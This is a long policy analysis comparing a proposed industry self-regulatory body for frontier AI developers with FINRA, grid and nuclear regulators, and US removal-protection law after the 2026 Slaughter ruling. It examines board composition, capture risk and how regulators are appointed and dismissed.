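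After the board adopts a new rule, the rule normally goes to the SEC, which invites public comment and then approves or rejects it. In April 2026, for example, the SEC opened proceedings on changes meant to help companies raise capital (FINRA, *SEC Requests Comment on Proposal to Facilitate Capital Formation*). Minor changes can move faster. That spring, FINRA filed one for immediate effect to let it send firms information requests electronically instead of by post.

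Anyone can comment on a proposal, but commenting takes time and expertise, and industry has more of both than most investors do. In the SEC's *Comments on FINRA Rulemaking*, the file on a proposed change to the rule on brokers' communications with the public includes letters from company executives and a note of a meeting between SEC staff and the Managed Funds Association, a hedge fund lobby group.

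When the merger took place in 2007, the SEC also approved by-law changes that balanced independent and industry board seats and reserved seven seats for firms of different sizes, according to FINRA. The independent members' advantage in numbers comes from the by-laws, not from federal law. The passage quoted in OpenJurist's *15 USC 78o3* requires only fair representation of members and at least one director who represents investors and the companies that issue securities and has no tie to a member firm.

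### Why a private body needs a government supervisor

The SEC's approval is legally required. The US Constitution gives Congress the power to make laws, and American courts limit how far Congress can pass that power on to private parties. Thomas explains that under the private nondelegation doctrine, an SRO's rules cannot take effect without government approval. Some courts have suggested that the supervising agency must also be able to rewrite those rules. The SEC has this power over every SRO it supervises but rarely uses it.

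The same concern applies to penalties. In 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington objected to FINRA's power to expel a firm before the SEC reviewed the merits of the case. FINRA changed its procedure, and in April 2026 a lower court rejected a broader challenge from the brokerage Alpine Securities, according to *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece that supports a similar body for AI with safeguards.

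An AI body could quickly run into this problem if its staff found a dangerous fault in a model that millions of people were already using and ordered the developer to withdraw it that afternoon. A court might treat the order like an expulsion and ask why no government official had reviewed it first. Thomas avoids much of this problem by leaving the heaviest penalties, such as suspending a released model, to the supervising agency. The SRO would keep the lighter ones, such as requiring extra tests for a borderline model.

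A purely voluntary body doesn't face these limits, because it has no public power to misuse. Thomas suggests an arrangement between the two for the period before Congress acts. The president could use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government organise industry for national defence, to sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers. The agreement would be exempt from antitrust law. The participating developers would write testing guidelines and send them to CAISI for approval, and federal agencies could refuse to buy from companies that ignored the approved guidelines. Developers that sell little to the government would have less reason to join.

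### Thomas's board for an AI body

Thomas first proposed an AI version of FINRA in April 2026, and his July article has the most detailed plan for its board. Member developers would jointly elect the industry governors. He prefers this to one seat per company, partly because a governor who needs votes from several developers is less able to push a rule that helps only one of them. One seat per company would also make the board too large once independent governors were added. He concedes that the founding companies may each insist on a seat, and would have the statute switch to elections once membership passed a set number.

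Board elections at an AI standards body would work differently from FINRA's because there are so few frontier developers. If five companies elected four governors, any two could trade votes, and each would have a good idea how the others had voted. FINRA's small firms can outvote a single large company's allies within their own group, but an AI body might have no small members.

Independent governors would hold a majority, with two or three more seats than industry. Hassabis had imagined winners of the Turing Award, the top prize in computer science, but Thomas doesn't think the independent governors need to be famous scientists. Technical staff would write the rules and a separate enforcement staff would run the tests, leaving the board to approve rules and settle disputes. Thomas therefore looks for people who understand AI but are above all good at questioning powerful companies, and compares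 them to activist investors. This seems right for most of the board's work, but if none of the independent governors could follow a technical argument, they would depend on the staff or the industry governors to judge whether a test was any good.

An independent candidate would need the votes of a majority of the industry governors and, separately, a majority of the sitting independents to join the board. Independents would hold a majority on the nominating committee. The supervising agency could veto a successful candidate but would not have to confirm each one, so it couldn't keep a seat empty by doing nothing. Congress would have to name the first independents in the statute or set up a selection committee with members from industry, the agency, civil society and politics, because there would be no sitting independents to approve them.

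Governors would serve staggered terms longer than a president's four years, and only the board could remove them, so some would always outlast the administration under which they joined. But Thomas doesn't limit how often the agency could veto candidates, so an administration could keep rejecting them until the board offered someone the administration liked.

### The arithmetic of a narrow majority

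Not counting the chief executive, twelve independents have a majority of only two over ten industry governors. If the industry governors all vote the same way and one independent joins them, the vote is 11 to 11 and the motion fails, so industry can block a rule but not pass one. If two independents join them, industry wins by 12 to 10.

Adding a thirteenth independent helps only a little. If one independent sided with industry, industry would still lose 11 to 12, so it could no longer block a rule with a single ally. With two allies, it would still have a majority of 12 to 11. Industry would need five allies for a majority only if independents outnumbered it by at least eight seats, which would require a board of at least 28 with ten industry governors.

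FINRA's by-laws require more independent governors than industry governors but let the board decide how many more. There were 13 independents in 2017, 12 in 2024 and 11 in August 2026, against 10 industry governors each time. The table shows how many independents the industry governors, voting together, would need to win a vote on each date if every governor attended.

| FINRA's board | Independents needed to pass a motion | Independents needed to block one |
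|---|---|---|
| 2017: 13 independent, 10 industry, chief executive | 3, or 2 if the chief executive joins | 2, or 1 if the chief executive joins |
| 2024: 12 independent, 10 industry, chief executive | 2, or 1 if the chief executive joins | 2, or 1 if the chief executive joins |
| 2026: 11 independent, 10 industry, chief executive | 2, or 1 if the chief executive joins | 1, or none if the chief executive joins |

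On FINRA's current 22-member board, the industry governors and the chief executive can together block any motion without any independent governor's support. A FINRA news release describes the independent seats as the majority, but there are 11 of them, exactly half.

Attendance also affects who controls a vote. A meeting needs a majority of the board and at least half of the independents, and governors cannot vote by proxy. If three of the eleven independents miss a meeting that everyone else attends, industry has ten of the 19 votes, enough to pass a rule without any other support. An AI body could prevent this by requiring every rule to win a majority of both the independents and the board.

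Industry governors won't always vote together. A small broker and a Wall Street bank want different things from their regulator, and a developer that sells access to its models has different interests from one that gives them away. Industry governors are most likely to unite in opposing rules that would burden them all, such as a long compulsory delay before each release, and the public would most need independent governors to defend those rules.

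Thomas's rule on appointments gives industry a second source of power. With ten industry governors, a candidate would need six of their votes, so five could block any candidate. In the early period, when each founding company might have its own seat, two out of three companies could block any independent candidate.

The rule would stop either side from filling the independent seats with its own allies, and would make it harder for companies to dismiss the board's decisions as the work of outsiders who know nothing about AI. But it would also favour candidates to whom no one strongly objects, so someone who had publicly criticised two or three developers would have little chance of a seat, even if the criticism was fair.

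Thomas also leaves open what happens if the two groups cannot agree. If the seats stayed empty, two vacancies would reduce the independents' 12–10 majority to a tie. FINRA avoids this by letting governors stay until a successor takes over, but here that would let the industry governors keep a sympathetic independent in place by rejecting every replacement. A deadline after which the sitting independents could choose alone would remove much of the incentive to stall.

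### What nuclear power and the electricity grid add

American nuclear utilities regulate themselves more privately. After the Three Mile Island accident, they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which uses peer inspections and gives plants confidential ratings. Insurance puts further pressure on plants that do badly. Joseph Rees, who studied the institute, argued that it worked because a government regulator backed it. If he is right, INPO is a poor precedent for SAFA, which would have the inspections and perhaps the ratings, but no regulator to back them.

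Parts of the INPO model would also be hard to copy. An OpenAI engineer who inspected an unreleased Anthropic model would see what Anthropic most wants to hide from OpenAI, so an AI body would probably need its own inspectors. Confidential ratings may make companies more willing to admit mistakes, but they also prevent the public from knowing whether a badly rated company has improved. Insurance would help only if developers bought enough of it for the price to matter and insurers trusted the ratings.

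Electricity grid regulation is a closer match for what Thomas proposes. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) is an SRO with an independent board, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) supervises it. NERC is also a counterexample to Kahn's claim in *A FINRA for AI?* (2026) that the SEC is the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to supervise SROs. Congress could put an AI body under an agency other than the SEC.

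FERC can order NERC to propose a standard on a particular subject, which matters because an industry body can protect its members by never writing a rule. According to Thomas, however, FERC cannot impose consequences if NERC's response is inadequate. The SEC's powers are almost the reverse, because it can change an SRO's rules directly. Thomas would give an AI supervisor both powers, along with a deadline.

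After July's attack on Hugging Face, for example, such an agency could have given the SRO 90 days to propose a rule on how developers isolate agents during hacking tests. If the proposal had been too vague, the agency could have imposed its own rule. Developers would usually prefer to write the rule themselves, which would give them a reason to write a good one.

A political agency could abuse this power to take over the rulebook. Thomas would limit the agency's edits to subjects listed in the statute, require public comment on its requests, and make it give reasons that a court could review. Those limits would restrain an agency that wanted to write bad rules, but they wouldn't address an agency's failure to request any rules.

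He also borrows from NERC's technical committee, whose industry experts can warn the board directly about new risks. Each AI developer would name a safety officer, and the officers would form a similar committee. An officer who signed off on a test might need an SRO licence that would stay valid if they changed employer. That could make it easier for an officer to refuse to sign, although the developer would still pay their salary.

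### Who counts as independent

This arithmetic holds only if the independent members really are independent. FINRA's by-laws bar them from having a "material business relationship" with a broker but don't define the phrase. Under the by-laws, someone is an industry governor if they have worked for a broker, or sat on its board other than as an independent director, within the past year. After that year, a former executive can take an independent seat as long as no material business relationship remains.

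William Heyman is the best-documented example of how loosely a board can classify its members. Andrew Stoltmann, a lawyer, and Benjamin Edwards, a law professor, traced his career in *FINRA Governance Review*, which PIABA (2017), an association of lawyers who represent investors, published while Heyman was FINRA's chair. They found that he had joined the board of NASD, FINRA's predecessor, as an industry governor. NASD reclassified him as "non-industry" in 2005 and as "public" in 2006, although he still worked for the same insurance company, Travelers. By 2017 he had been on the board for about fourteen years, despite the limit of two consecutive three-year terms. He was also a director of a bank that owned a FINRA member firm.

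PIABA's members make their living from disputes with brokers, so they have reasons to want a tougher FINRA. But their motives don't change the facts about Heyman's titles and directorships. The case shows that a regulator can shift the balance of power on its board without changing the number of seats.

The board looks more mixed today. Of the eleven independents on FINRA's list, one was chief financial officer of the investment bank Piper Sandler and another was chief information officer of Morgan Stanley. The others include two former SEC directors, a former head of Ontario's securities regulator and the top lawyer of a Texas teachers' pension fund. A former banker may understand the industry's tricks better than anyone and have no wish to protect the industry. But FINRA's margin is so thin that two members who tend to share the industry's views are enough to decide a vote.

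The SEC supervises FINRA and ought to catch such problems. But according to Stoltmann and Edwards, a 2012 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the SEC had done little or no oversight of FINRA's governance. The SEC said it periodically checked whether the board had the right mix of members, but it had not examined conflicts of interest.

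These definitions would be even harder to write for AI. Former employees of a developer may still own shares in it, and academics may rely on a developer for research grants or computing time. Under a one-year rule like FINRA's, a researcher could leave OpenAI in January 2027 and count as independent in February 2028 while holding stock worth millions of dollars, unless shares counted as a material tie. Thomas mentions FINRA's definition but doesn't propose a stricter one, and his plan would be stronger if he did.

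The SEC's rules for its own staff are a possible model. They forbid staff from working for or serving on the board of any company the SEC regulates, and from doing any other outside work in the securities industry. An equivalent rule for AI would exclude many of the people who know the subject best, so it would probably have to allow past employment in the industry while requiring board members to sell their shares in AI companies.

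Another option is to change who chooses the independent members. When FINRA was being created, the Massachusetts securities regulator argued that investors' representatives should select its independent governors, and suggested groups such as the Consumer Federation of America and the American Association of Retired Persons. Those groups would have had little reason to pick someone sympathetic to brokers. It is less obvious who should choose for an AI body. A serious accident could harm almost anyone, but no organisation represents all those people, and any list Congress wrote would start a fight over which groups to include.

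### Whether the industry would capture the board

FINRA's predecessor, NASD, provides some of the clearest evidence of capture. In the 1990s, academics worked out that NASD's members had colluded to widen the gap between the prices at which they bought and sold shares, which raised profits across the industry. It then emerged that NASD had long known the relevant facts and done nothing to protect the public. NASD agreed to a majority of non-industry governors only after the scandal.

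Critics say the problem has outlasted that reform. Kahn reports that Brad Bennett, FINRA's former head of enforcement, thinks its fines are too low, and that some large brokers find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine than to comply. In 2022 FINRA began to enforce a rule that lets it label high-risk firms as "restricted". It applied the label to no firms in the first year, while SLCG, a consulting firm, found at least 13 that it thought deserved it. SLCG advises lawyers who bring cases against brokers, so its count is hardly neutral, but it is still striking that FINRA restricted no firms at all.

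FINRA is now loosening its supervision of firms further. Some will go six years between examinations instead of four, according to FinTech Global's *FINRA loosens grip as deregulation push accelerates*. Two outsiders with industry ties have also reviewed FINRA's enforcement work. At a congressional hearing in 2026, an investor advocate called FINRA's rewrite of its rulebook a path to "securities industry appeasement", according to PIABA's *FINRA’s Rulebook Revamp Takes a Beating at House Hearing*. The witnesses generally wanted FINRA to stay independent, but with closer SEC supervision.

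None of this proves the board is captured. A regulator might examine low-risk firms less often to spend more time on dangerous ones. Robert Cook, FINRA's chief executive, says he cares more about the right outcome than the number of cases or the size of fines. Curtis told FINRA's annual conference that he was a "firm believer" in self-regulation, according to FINRA (2026). But FINRA supervises his firm, so his confidence won't persuade many sceptics.

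Stoltmann and Edwards quoted Hester Peirce, then President Trump's nominee to the SEC, who made the opposite criticism, that FINRA was too independent of government, the industry and the public. In her view, a board that picks most of its own members answers to nobody in particular. The same complaint could be made about Thomas's AI board.

Thomas argues that rivalry between developers would help prevent capture. Each rule burdens some developers more than others, so at least one company should always want it enforced against its competitors. The statute would also require the SRO to enforce its rules, and the supervising agency could punish it for failing to do so or act against a developer directly. He thinks full-time staff who report to the board would come to feel loyal to the SRO rather than to any one developer.

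Rivalry is the weakest of these protections. It works when a rule hurts some companies more than others, but NASD's members were rivals too, and they still profited together at their customers' expense. The agency's power to step in is a stronger protection, provided that the agency has enough expert staff to notice when the SRO is being lenient and doesn't rely on the SRO for all of its information.

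A Washington Examiner article proposes that any compulsory AI scheme expire after five years unless it has shown that it improved security without becoming a cartel of the largest developers. An expiry date would force Congress to look at the evidence. It would also give developers who hope to be free of the scheme five years to lobby for it to lapse.

### The developers left outside

Start-ups and open-model developers worry that even a fully independent board could write rules that suit the largest companies. A requirement to have a hundred-person security team would cost Google almost nothing relative to its size, but it could bankrupt a start-up. FINRA at least reserves three board seats for small firms.

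Thomas's main protection is to have the supervising agency, not the SRO, decide who has to join, because incumbents would be tempted to choose the criteria that most hurt their competitors. He also wants the criteria to bring in start-ups that build new frontier models, so that they can vote on the rules, and he argues that taking part would cost very little compared with training such a model. That is true of attending meetings, but complying with the rules could cost a great deal more, and a start-up with one vote among several much larger companies would struggle to change them.

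Companies that offer open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, would have no part in the SRO. They would follow rules written by the supervising agency, which could keep a public register of approved models and test them at public expense. A company that used one would have to declare, under penalty, that it had not weakened the safeguards. This arrangement would protect open models from a board run partly by their competitors, but their developers would have no vote on safety standards that the agency might later apply to them. Hassabis's plan would instead give the open-source community seats on the board.

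Foreign developers would have to follow the rules without voting on them or sitting on the board. Thomas argues that foreign nationals could not get the security clearances needed for sensitive tests, and that Congress would never let a Chinese company help write rules for the American market. He points out that foreign companies already list their shares on American exchanges under rules they did not help write.

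The argument is convincing for Moonshot but weaker for a Canadian company such as Cohere. Much of the board's work, such as deciding how quickly companies must report an accident, would involve no secrets. The statute could let developers from allied countries vote on such matters but exclude them from the classified tests, although American companies might then ask for the same rights in Canada.

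## Who appoints and dismisses the heads of a government regulator

An industry-funded body with legal force would still answer to a government agency, and Amodei and Newsom want government to regulate developers directly. In either case, whoever can appoint and dismiss the agency's heads has considerable influence over which models reach the public. Since 1974, the United States has had detailed rules for appointing and dismissing the commissioners who license nuclear reactors. The rules allowed a president to dismiss a commissioner only for a stated cause. President Trump dismissed one without stating a cause in June 2025, and a year later the Supreme Court ruled, in a case about a different agency, that he could make such dismissals.

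### The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rules

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects American nuclear power plants and can order them to shut down. *Establishment and transfers*, the section of the U.S. Code that created the NRC, makes it an independent commission of five members, all US citizens.

| Rule | What it is meant to prevent |
|---|---|
| Five commissioners decide by majority vote | One person's bad judgement settling a case |
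| The president nominates commissioners and the Senate confirms them | A president giving seats to unqualified allies |
| Each term lasts five years, and one ends every 30 June | A new president replacing everyone at once |
| No more than three commissioners may belong to one party | One party holding every seat |
| The president may dismiss a commissioner only for stated causes | Dismissal as punishment for an unwelcome decision |
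| Commissioners may not have any other job or business | Commissioners earning money from companies they regulate |

Lawyers call the limit on dismissal "removal protection". Under the U.S. Code, the permitted causes are "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The president could dismiss a commissioner who took bribes or stopped coming to work. Until 2025, most lawyers read the law as barring the president from dismissing a commissioner for voting against a reactor that the president wanted.

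Even with staggered terms, a president who takes office in January has normally filled three of the five seats within two and a half years, and four by the end of the term, because one seat opens each June. *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (Caputo, 2024) points out that governors of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, have much longer staggered terms of 14 years. The Federal Reserve has seven governors, so a seat normally opens only every two years and a president fills two of them in a four-year term.

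The limit on how many seats one party can hold is also fairly loose, because it applies to party membership, not opinions. A president can fill the remaining seats with independents or members of the other party who agree with him.

A new president can also change who runs the agency from day to day without waiting for a vacancy. He picks the chairman from among the five commissioners, and the chairman is the NRC's principal executive officer, who appoints and supervises its staff, according to the legal reference site FindLaw. Trump replaced Christopher Hanson with David Wright as chairman on his first day back in office in January 2025.

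The Senate can weaken the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) by not voting on a nominee. NRC commissioners must leave when their terms end, even if nobody has replaced them, whereas FINRA's governors stay until a successor takes over. Jeff Baran left the NRC in June 2023 because the Senate had not voted on his renomination. For about a year and a half afterward, the commission had four members, so its votes could tie.

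### Separating the regulator from the promoter

Until 1975 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) did the NRC's job, but it also built nuclear weapons, paid for reactor research and encouraged utilities to build nuclear plants. The same commissioners therefore promoted reactors and decided whether they were safe. Public hearings in 1972 exposed the conflict, when engineers working on government research testified that they doubted the emergency cooling systems the AEC had accepted.

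The U.S. Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) through the *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974*. The Act moved the AEC's licensing work to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and gave its other functions to a separate administrator, whose agency became part of the Department of Energy in 1977. Congress stated in the Act that separating regulation from the AEC's other work was in the public interest.

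An official who has to both promote an industry and regulate its safety must trade one job against the other. Promotion brings quick, visible rewards, since a minister can open a new plant and count the jobs, while the reward for caution is an accident that doesn't happen, which nobody sees. A single agency can also make this trade-off in private, whereas two agencies have to disagree in a way that outsiders can see.

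The separation between regulating nuclear energy and promoting it has never been complete. In 2024 Congress told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to rewrite its mission statement so that its licensing would not unnecessarily limit the use of nuclear energy. That may have been a reasonable response to slow licensing, but it shows that a legislature can put some promotion back into a regulator's mandate without reorganizing any departments.

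CAISI, the American testing unit, is part of the Commerce Department, whose main purpose is to help American business. Britain's AI Security Institute belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which also tries to attract AI investment. This conflict of interest is mild now because neither body can stop a company from selling anything. It would be much more serious if Congress gave CAISI the power to license models, because a commerce secretary could be trying to persuade a foreign government to buy an American model while overseeing the people deciding whether it was too dangerous to release.

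The best argument for leaving an AI regulator in a ministry that also promotes the industry is that expertise is scarce. Developers already give CAISI early access to their models, and a new agency would have to compete for the same few engineers. But a separate regulator wouldn't need its own laboratories. The NRC still pays the Department of Energy's national laboratories to do research for it.

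FERC supervises the electricity grid's self-regulatory body. The U.S. Code's *Appointment and administration* section establishes it as an independent commission within the Department of Energy, with five members, five-year terms and the same limits on party membership and dismissal as the NRC. The energy secretary cannot give its members orders. An AI regulator could similarly share a payroll and a computing cluster with the Commerce Department without taking orders from the commerce secretary.

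### Davis-Besse and the limits of the rules

In 2001 the NRC was a separate agency whose commissioners had protection from removal, but it still made a serious mistake. That August it asked the operators of the plants most at risk of a particular kind of cracking to inspect their reactors by the end of the year. FirstEnergy, which ran the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, wanted to wait until the end of March 2002, when it already planned to shut the reactor down for refuelling. NRC staff drafted an order to close the plant but then accepted a compromise date of 16 February.

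In March workers found that leaking boric acid had eaten a hole about the size of a football through roughly six inches of steel in the reactor's lid. Only a stainless-steel lining less than half an inch thick was holding back the high-pressure cooling water.

The NRC's inspector general reported in December 2002 that the agency had let the plant keep running largely to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown. The inspector general also found that the NRC seemed to want absolute proof of a safety problem before it would close a plant, when it should have asked whether it had reasonable assurance that the plant was safe. Richard Meserve, the NRC's chairman, rejected the conclusion about costs. In 2004 the Government Accountability Office concluded that the NRC should have found the corrosion earlier and that its estimate of the risk was flawed.

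Removal protection had almost no bearing on this decision. Senior staff made it, not the commissioners, and no president was threatening to dismiss anyone. The staff knew exactly how much a shutdown would cost the company but could only guess how much delaying it might harm the public. An AI regulator would face the same imbalance whenever a developer could calculate its losses from each week a model was held back, and protecting the agency's leaders from dismissal would do little to correct it.

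### Japan before and after Fukushima

From 2001, Japan's nuclear regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, was part of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which also promoted the building and export of Japanese reactors. Officials moved between safety jobs and jobs promoting nuclear power during their careers, so a safety inspector might later work for people whose plans he had obstructed.

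On 11 March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant and cut off its power, and three reactors melted down. A commission set up by Japan's parliament reported in July 2012 that the disaster was man-made and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). It found that TEPCO and the regulators had known since 2006 that a tsunami that reached the level of the site could cause a total loss of power. The regulators had also failed to tell TEPCO about emergency measures that American plants had adopted after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The commission thought those measures might have prevented the accident.

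An agency that reports to a minister who has promised more reactors has a strong reason not to look for problems that would close existing ones. But the reporting line wasn't the only problem. The commission also found that the regulators had less expertise than the companies they supervised, and moving them to another ministry wouldn't have fixed that by itself.

Japan abolished the agency in September 2012 and created the Nuclear Regulation Authority, which is attached to the environment ministry. The prime minister appoints its chair and four other commissioners for five-year terms, with the consent of both houses of the Diet. People who work for nuclear operators cannot serve, and the prime minister can dismiss a commissioner only on grounds set out in the law, such as misconduct. Officials who join the authority's staff generally cannot return to the ministries that promote nuclear power.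 Unlike the American law on the NRC's commissioners, this rule covers the people who do the inspecting, who far outnumber the commissioners.

The new rules had their own gaps. Parliament was so divided in 2012 that the government used an emergency clause to appoint the first five commissioners without its consent. Both houses consented five months later. Two of the five received only two-year terms, so that later terms would be staggered. One was Kunihiko Shimazaki, a seismologist who had pressed power companies hard about earthquake risks. When the two terms ended in 2014, the government appointed two new commissioners, one of them a nuclear engineer with past ties to the industry. Whatever its reasons, the government did not have to dismiss anyone, so the limits on dismissal did not apply. A government that wants a softer regulator can usually wait for commissioners' terms to end. A single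 long term with no reappointment would make that wait longer, and commissioners would not have to please the government to keep their jobs.

### What changed in the United States

The White House began to take more control of independent agencies in February 2025. For decades, presidents had required ordinary departments to send important draft rules to the White House Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, which reviews the rules' costs and benefits. Executive Order 14215 extended this review to many independent agencies, as Justice Neil Gorsuch notes in his separate opinion in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026). In May 2025, President Trump signed another order that required the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months and to revise its rules.

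On 13 June 2025 the White House dismissed Hanson, the former NRC chairman, in a short email that gave no cause. His term had four years left. Hanson said that the dismissal broke existing law and long-standing precedent. A White House spokeswoman said that organisations work better when their leaders work toward the same goals.

In *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), the Supreme Court held that President Roosevelt could not dismiss a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) over a political disagreement, and Congress relied on that ruling to create dozens of independent agencies. In March 2025, Trump dismissed FTC commissioner Rebecca Slaughter and told her only that her service was "inconsistent with [the Trump] Administration's priorities", according to Texas Public Radio's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). She sued, and the case reached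 the Supreme Court.

The Court ruled against her by six votes to three on 29 June 2026. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, and that anyone who uses that power on his behalf must be removable at will. The FTC uses that power when it writes binding rules, investigates companies, decides cases against them, and sues them in federal court. The Court held the FTC's removal protection unconstitutional and overruled whatever remained of the 1935 decision.

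The NRC wasn't part of the case, and Roberts wrote that the Court was not deciding the fate of officials outside it. But members of at least eight independent agencies had challenged their dismissals in court (Congressional Research Service, *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*), so the ruling was bound to matter beyond the FTC. *Supreme Court hands Trump new power over independent agencies* (Clark, Cheuk and Farah, 2026) reported on the day of the decision that critics expect a president to use it against the NRC and FERC. The NRC's protection seems unlikely to survive, because the NRC also writes binding rules and enforces them against companies. An American AI regulator that licensed models would be in the same position.

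Most of the NRC rules in the table would formally remain in force, since the Court normally strikes out an unconstitutional removal clause and leaves the rest of the statute alone. But the other rules depend on that clause, as Justice Sonia Sotomayor explained in her dissent. Without it, a president can get around the limit on party membership by dismissing everyone from the other party, as happened at the FTC. He can also end a five-year term after five months, or dismiss commissioners until only the chairman is left.

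*Slaughter* also affects the Treasury's July plan to put an AI body under the SEC. Gorsuch points out that the SEC's statute never had a removal clause. People assumed that its members had the same protection as those of other independent agencies. There is little basis for that assumption after *Slaughter*, so the agency supervising the AI body would answer to the president even if the body's own board did not.

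### The exceptions

The Court still allows Congress to create independent agencies that help it with its own work and don't exercise executive power. Roberts contrasted the power to sue with powers "of an investigative and informative nature", which can assist Congress. A body that tested AI models and reported the results to Congress might therefore keep its removal protection. It could tell the public that a model was good at planning cyberattacks, but it couldn't stop the developer from releasing the model. If Congress later gave the testers the power to license models, the president would gain the power to dismiss them.

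Even the weaker version would be legally risky for Congress. The Court expressly declined to say where executive power begins, and a rule forcing developers to hand over their models might count as an exercise of that power.

The Federal Reserve is the best-known exception. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, the Court upheld removal protection for the Federal Reserve's governors by five votes to four. Troutman Energy Report's *Supreme Court Ends For-Cause Removal Protections for Members of Independent Federal Agencies* (2026) quotes Roberts's explanation that the founders believed "monetary policy should not be subject to political interference". Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who had joined the majority in *Slaughter*, dissented in *Cook* and wrote that the two decisions were in "serious tension", according to Talking Points Memo.

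Supporters of an independent AI regulator could use the practical argument for the Federal Reserve's independence, since politicians may be as tempted to rush out a model before an election as to cut interest rates. The historical argument would be much harder to use, because the Supreme Court connected the Federal Reserve to national banks that Congress chartered in the country's first decades, and nothing comparable exists for AI.

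*Slaughter* also doesn't bind the states, because it rests on the part of the federal Constitution that describes the president's powers. California could protect the heads of its own AI regulator from removal if the state's constitution allowed it.

### Elected control or insulation

Roberts argues for presidential control because voters know whom to punish for a regulator's failure if one elected person is responsible for every regulator. When a commission fails and its members are protected from dismissal, the president can say that he had no power over it, and the commissioners never face an election. The U.S. Supreme Court majority also doubted that such agencies are ever free of political influence, because an agency that doesn't depend on the president tends to depend more on Congress.

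The history of the 1935 case supports him. William Humphrey, the commissioner Roosevelt dismissed, had removal protection but was not a neutral expert. He was a former congressman who had failed to win a Senate seat. According to Gorsuch, he seems to have got the job mainly through loyalty to the Republican party, and he had close links to timber companies that had suffered from an FTC investigation.

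This argument is strong for the largest decisions about AI. Scientists can help estimate how likely a model is to assist a terrorist, but their expertise cannot determine how much of that risk a country should accept in return for better medicines or faster economic growth. The people who will live with the consequences have a good claim to make that choice through someone they elected.

Accountability to a president is a blunt tool, though. Voters choose a president on the economy, immigration and dozens of other subjects, and can't vote separately on how he handled an AI test. If the test is secret, they may never learn that there was anything to blame him for. (Secrecy would hide the mistakes of protected commissioners just as well, so this isn't a point in favour of insulation.)

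Caputo gives the standard argument for insulating agencies from the president, which is that a president who controlled the central bank could stimulate the economy before every election and leave someone else to deal with the damage. Sotomayor adds that companies and ordinary people plan their lives on the assumption that at least some government decisions depend on law and expertise instead of political favour. She also notes that a president keeps plenty of influence over an insulated agency, because he usually names its chair and shapes its budget.

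With so few frontier developers, the danger of favouritism is greater in AI than in most industries. A president could reward one company or punish another with only a handful of decisions, and the public would struggle to tell a grudge from a genuine safety concern. Gorsuch, who voted with the majority, similarly warned that a president could now combine the powers of several agencies against a business that was out of favour. In his example, a business that survived an investigation by the communications regulator might then face a new rule from the FTC.

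The nuclear cases don't settle whether the heads of a regulator should be protected from dismissal. At Davis-Besse and Fukushima, regulators failed because they were too close to the industry or to a ministry that promoted it, not because a politician had dismissed an honest regulator. Hanson's dismissal is too recent for anyone to connect it with a safety problem. The evidence is stronger for separating regulators from the industry's promoters than for protecting them from removal. The United States can still separate them, since the Supreme Court has ruled out only removal protection.

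Insulating a regulator from politicians seems most useful for decisions about a particular company's model, where favouritism is the main danger, and least useful for deciding how much risk the country should accept. Elected politicians could set the acceptable level of risk in a public rule, and the regulator could apply it to each model. In the United States, Congress could no longer stop a president from dismissing the heads of such a regulator, but it could still require them to publish their findings and reasons, with any secrets removed, before a model was released. The public would then already know what they had found if the president later dismissed them.

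### Appointments at AI bodies so far

ControlAI, a group that campaigns against the development of superintelligent AI, has proposed one of the most powerful national regulators. In *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, it proposes that governments turn their existing AI safety institutes into independent regulators. Developers would need a licence to train any model that used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, a tenth of Thomas's threshold for membership. Data centres and some applications would also need licences. An AI Safety Board would set the thresholds and could order a shutdown, and a Scientific Advisory Group would advise the board on new capabilities and risks.

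The plan calls these regulators independent but doesn't say who would appoint the board, how long its members would serve or who could dismiss them. That is a large omission for a board with so much power, and the answer would vary by country. In the United States the board would exercise executive power, so after *Slaughter* the president could dismiss all of its members for refusing to license a model. In Britain, Parliament could give the members of the same board as much protection from dismissal as it chose. The scientific advisers might be easier to protect in the United States because they would only give advice, but the board could ignore that advice.

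In August 2026, Ireland's government appointed the chairwoman and board of a national AI Office, which will coordinate how the country applies the EU's AI rules, according to The Irish Times' *Government appoints chairwoman and board of new AI body* (2026). The AI Act requires the national authorities that enforce it to act independently and without bias, but it mostly lets each country decide how to choose their heads. Ireland has an interest in keeping technology companies happy because Google, Meta and OpenAI all have European headquarters in Dublin. However, the European Commission supervises the largest general-purpose models itself, which lowers the stakes of Ireland's appointments.

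Appointments at Britain's AI Security Institute are less formal. On 23 September 2026 the government announced that Jade Leung would become the institute's vice-chair and security adviser to its AI Taskforce. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) gives no length of term or grounds for dismissal. This is a normal way to fill an advisory post, and it lets a government bring in a respected expert quickly.

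Leung had until then been both the institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI. Narayan thanked her for building up the institute and for establishing AI Growth Zones, areas the government has set aside for data centres. One person was therefore helping both to test AI models for danger and to expand the industry, the same combination of jobs that Congress split up in 1974. There is no sign that her dual role affected any of the institute's tests, and the institute cannot punish companies anyway.

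She will also take a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution. An NRC commissioner could not do so, because the law forbids commissioners from holding any other job. A ban that strict would drive away some of an advisory institute's best people for little benefit. If Britain followed ControlAI's plan and gave the institute the power to refuse licences, Parliament would have to decide which outside jobs the institute's leaders could keep, how long they would serve and who could dismiss them.

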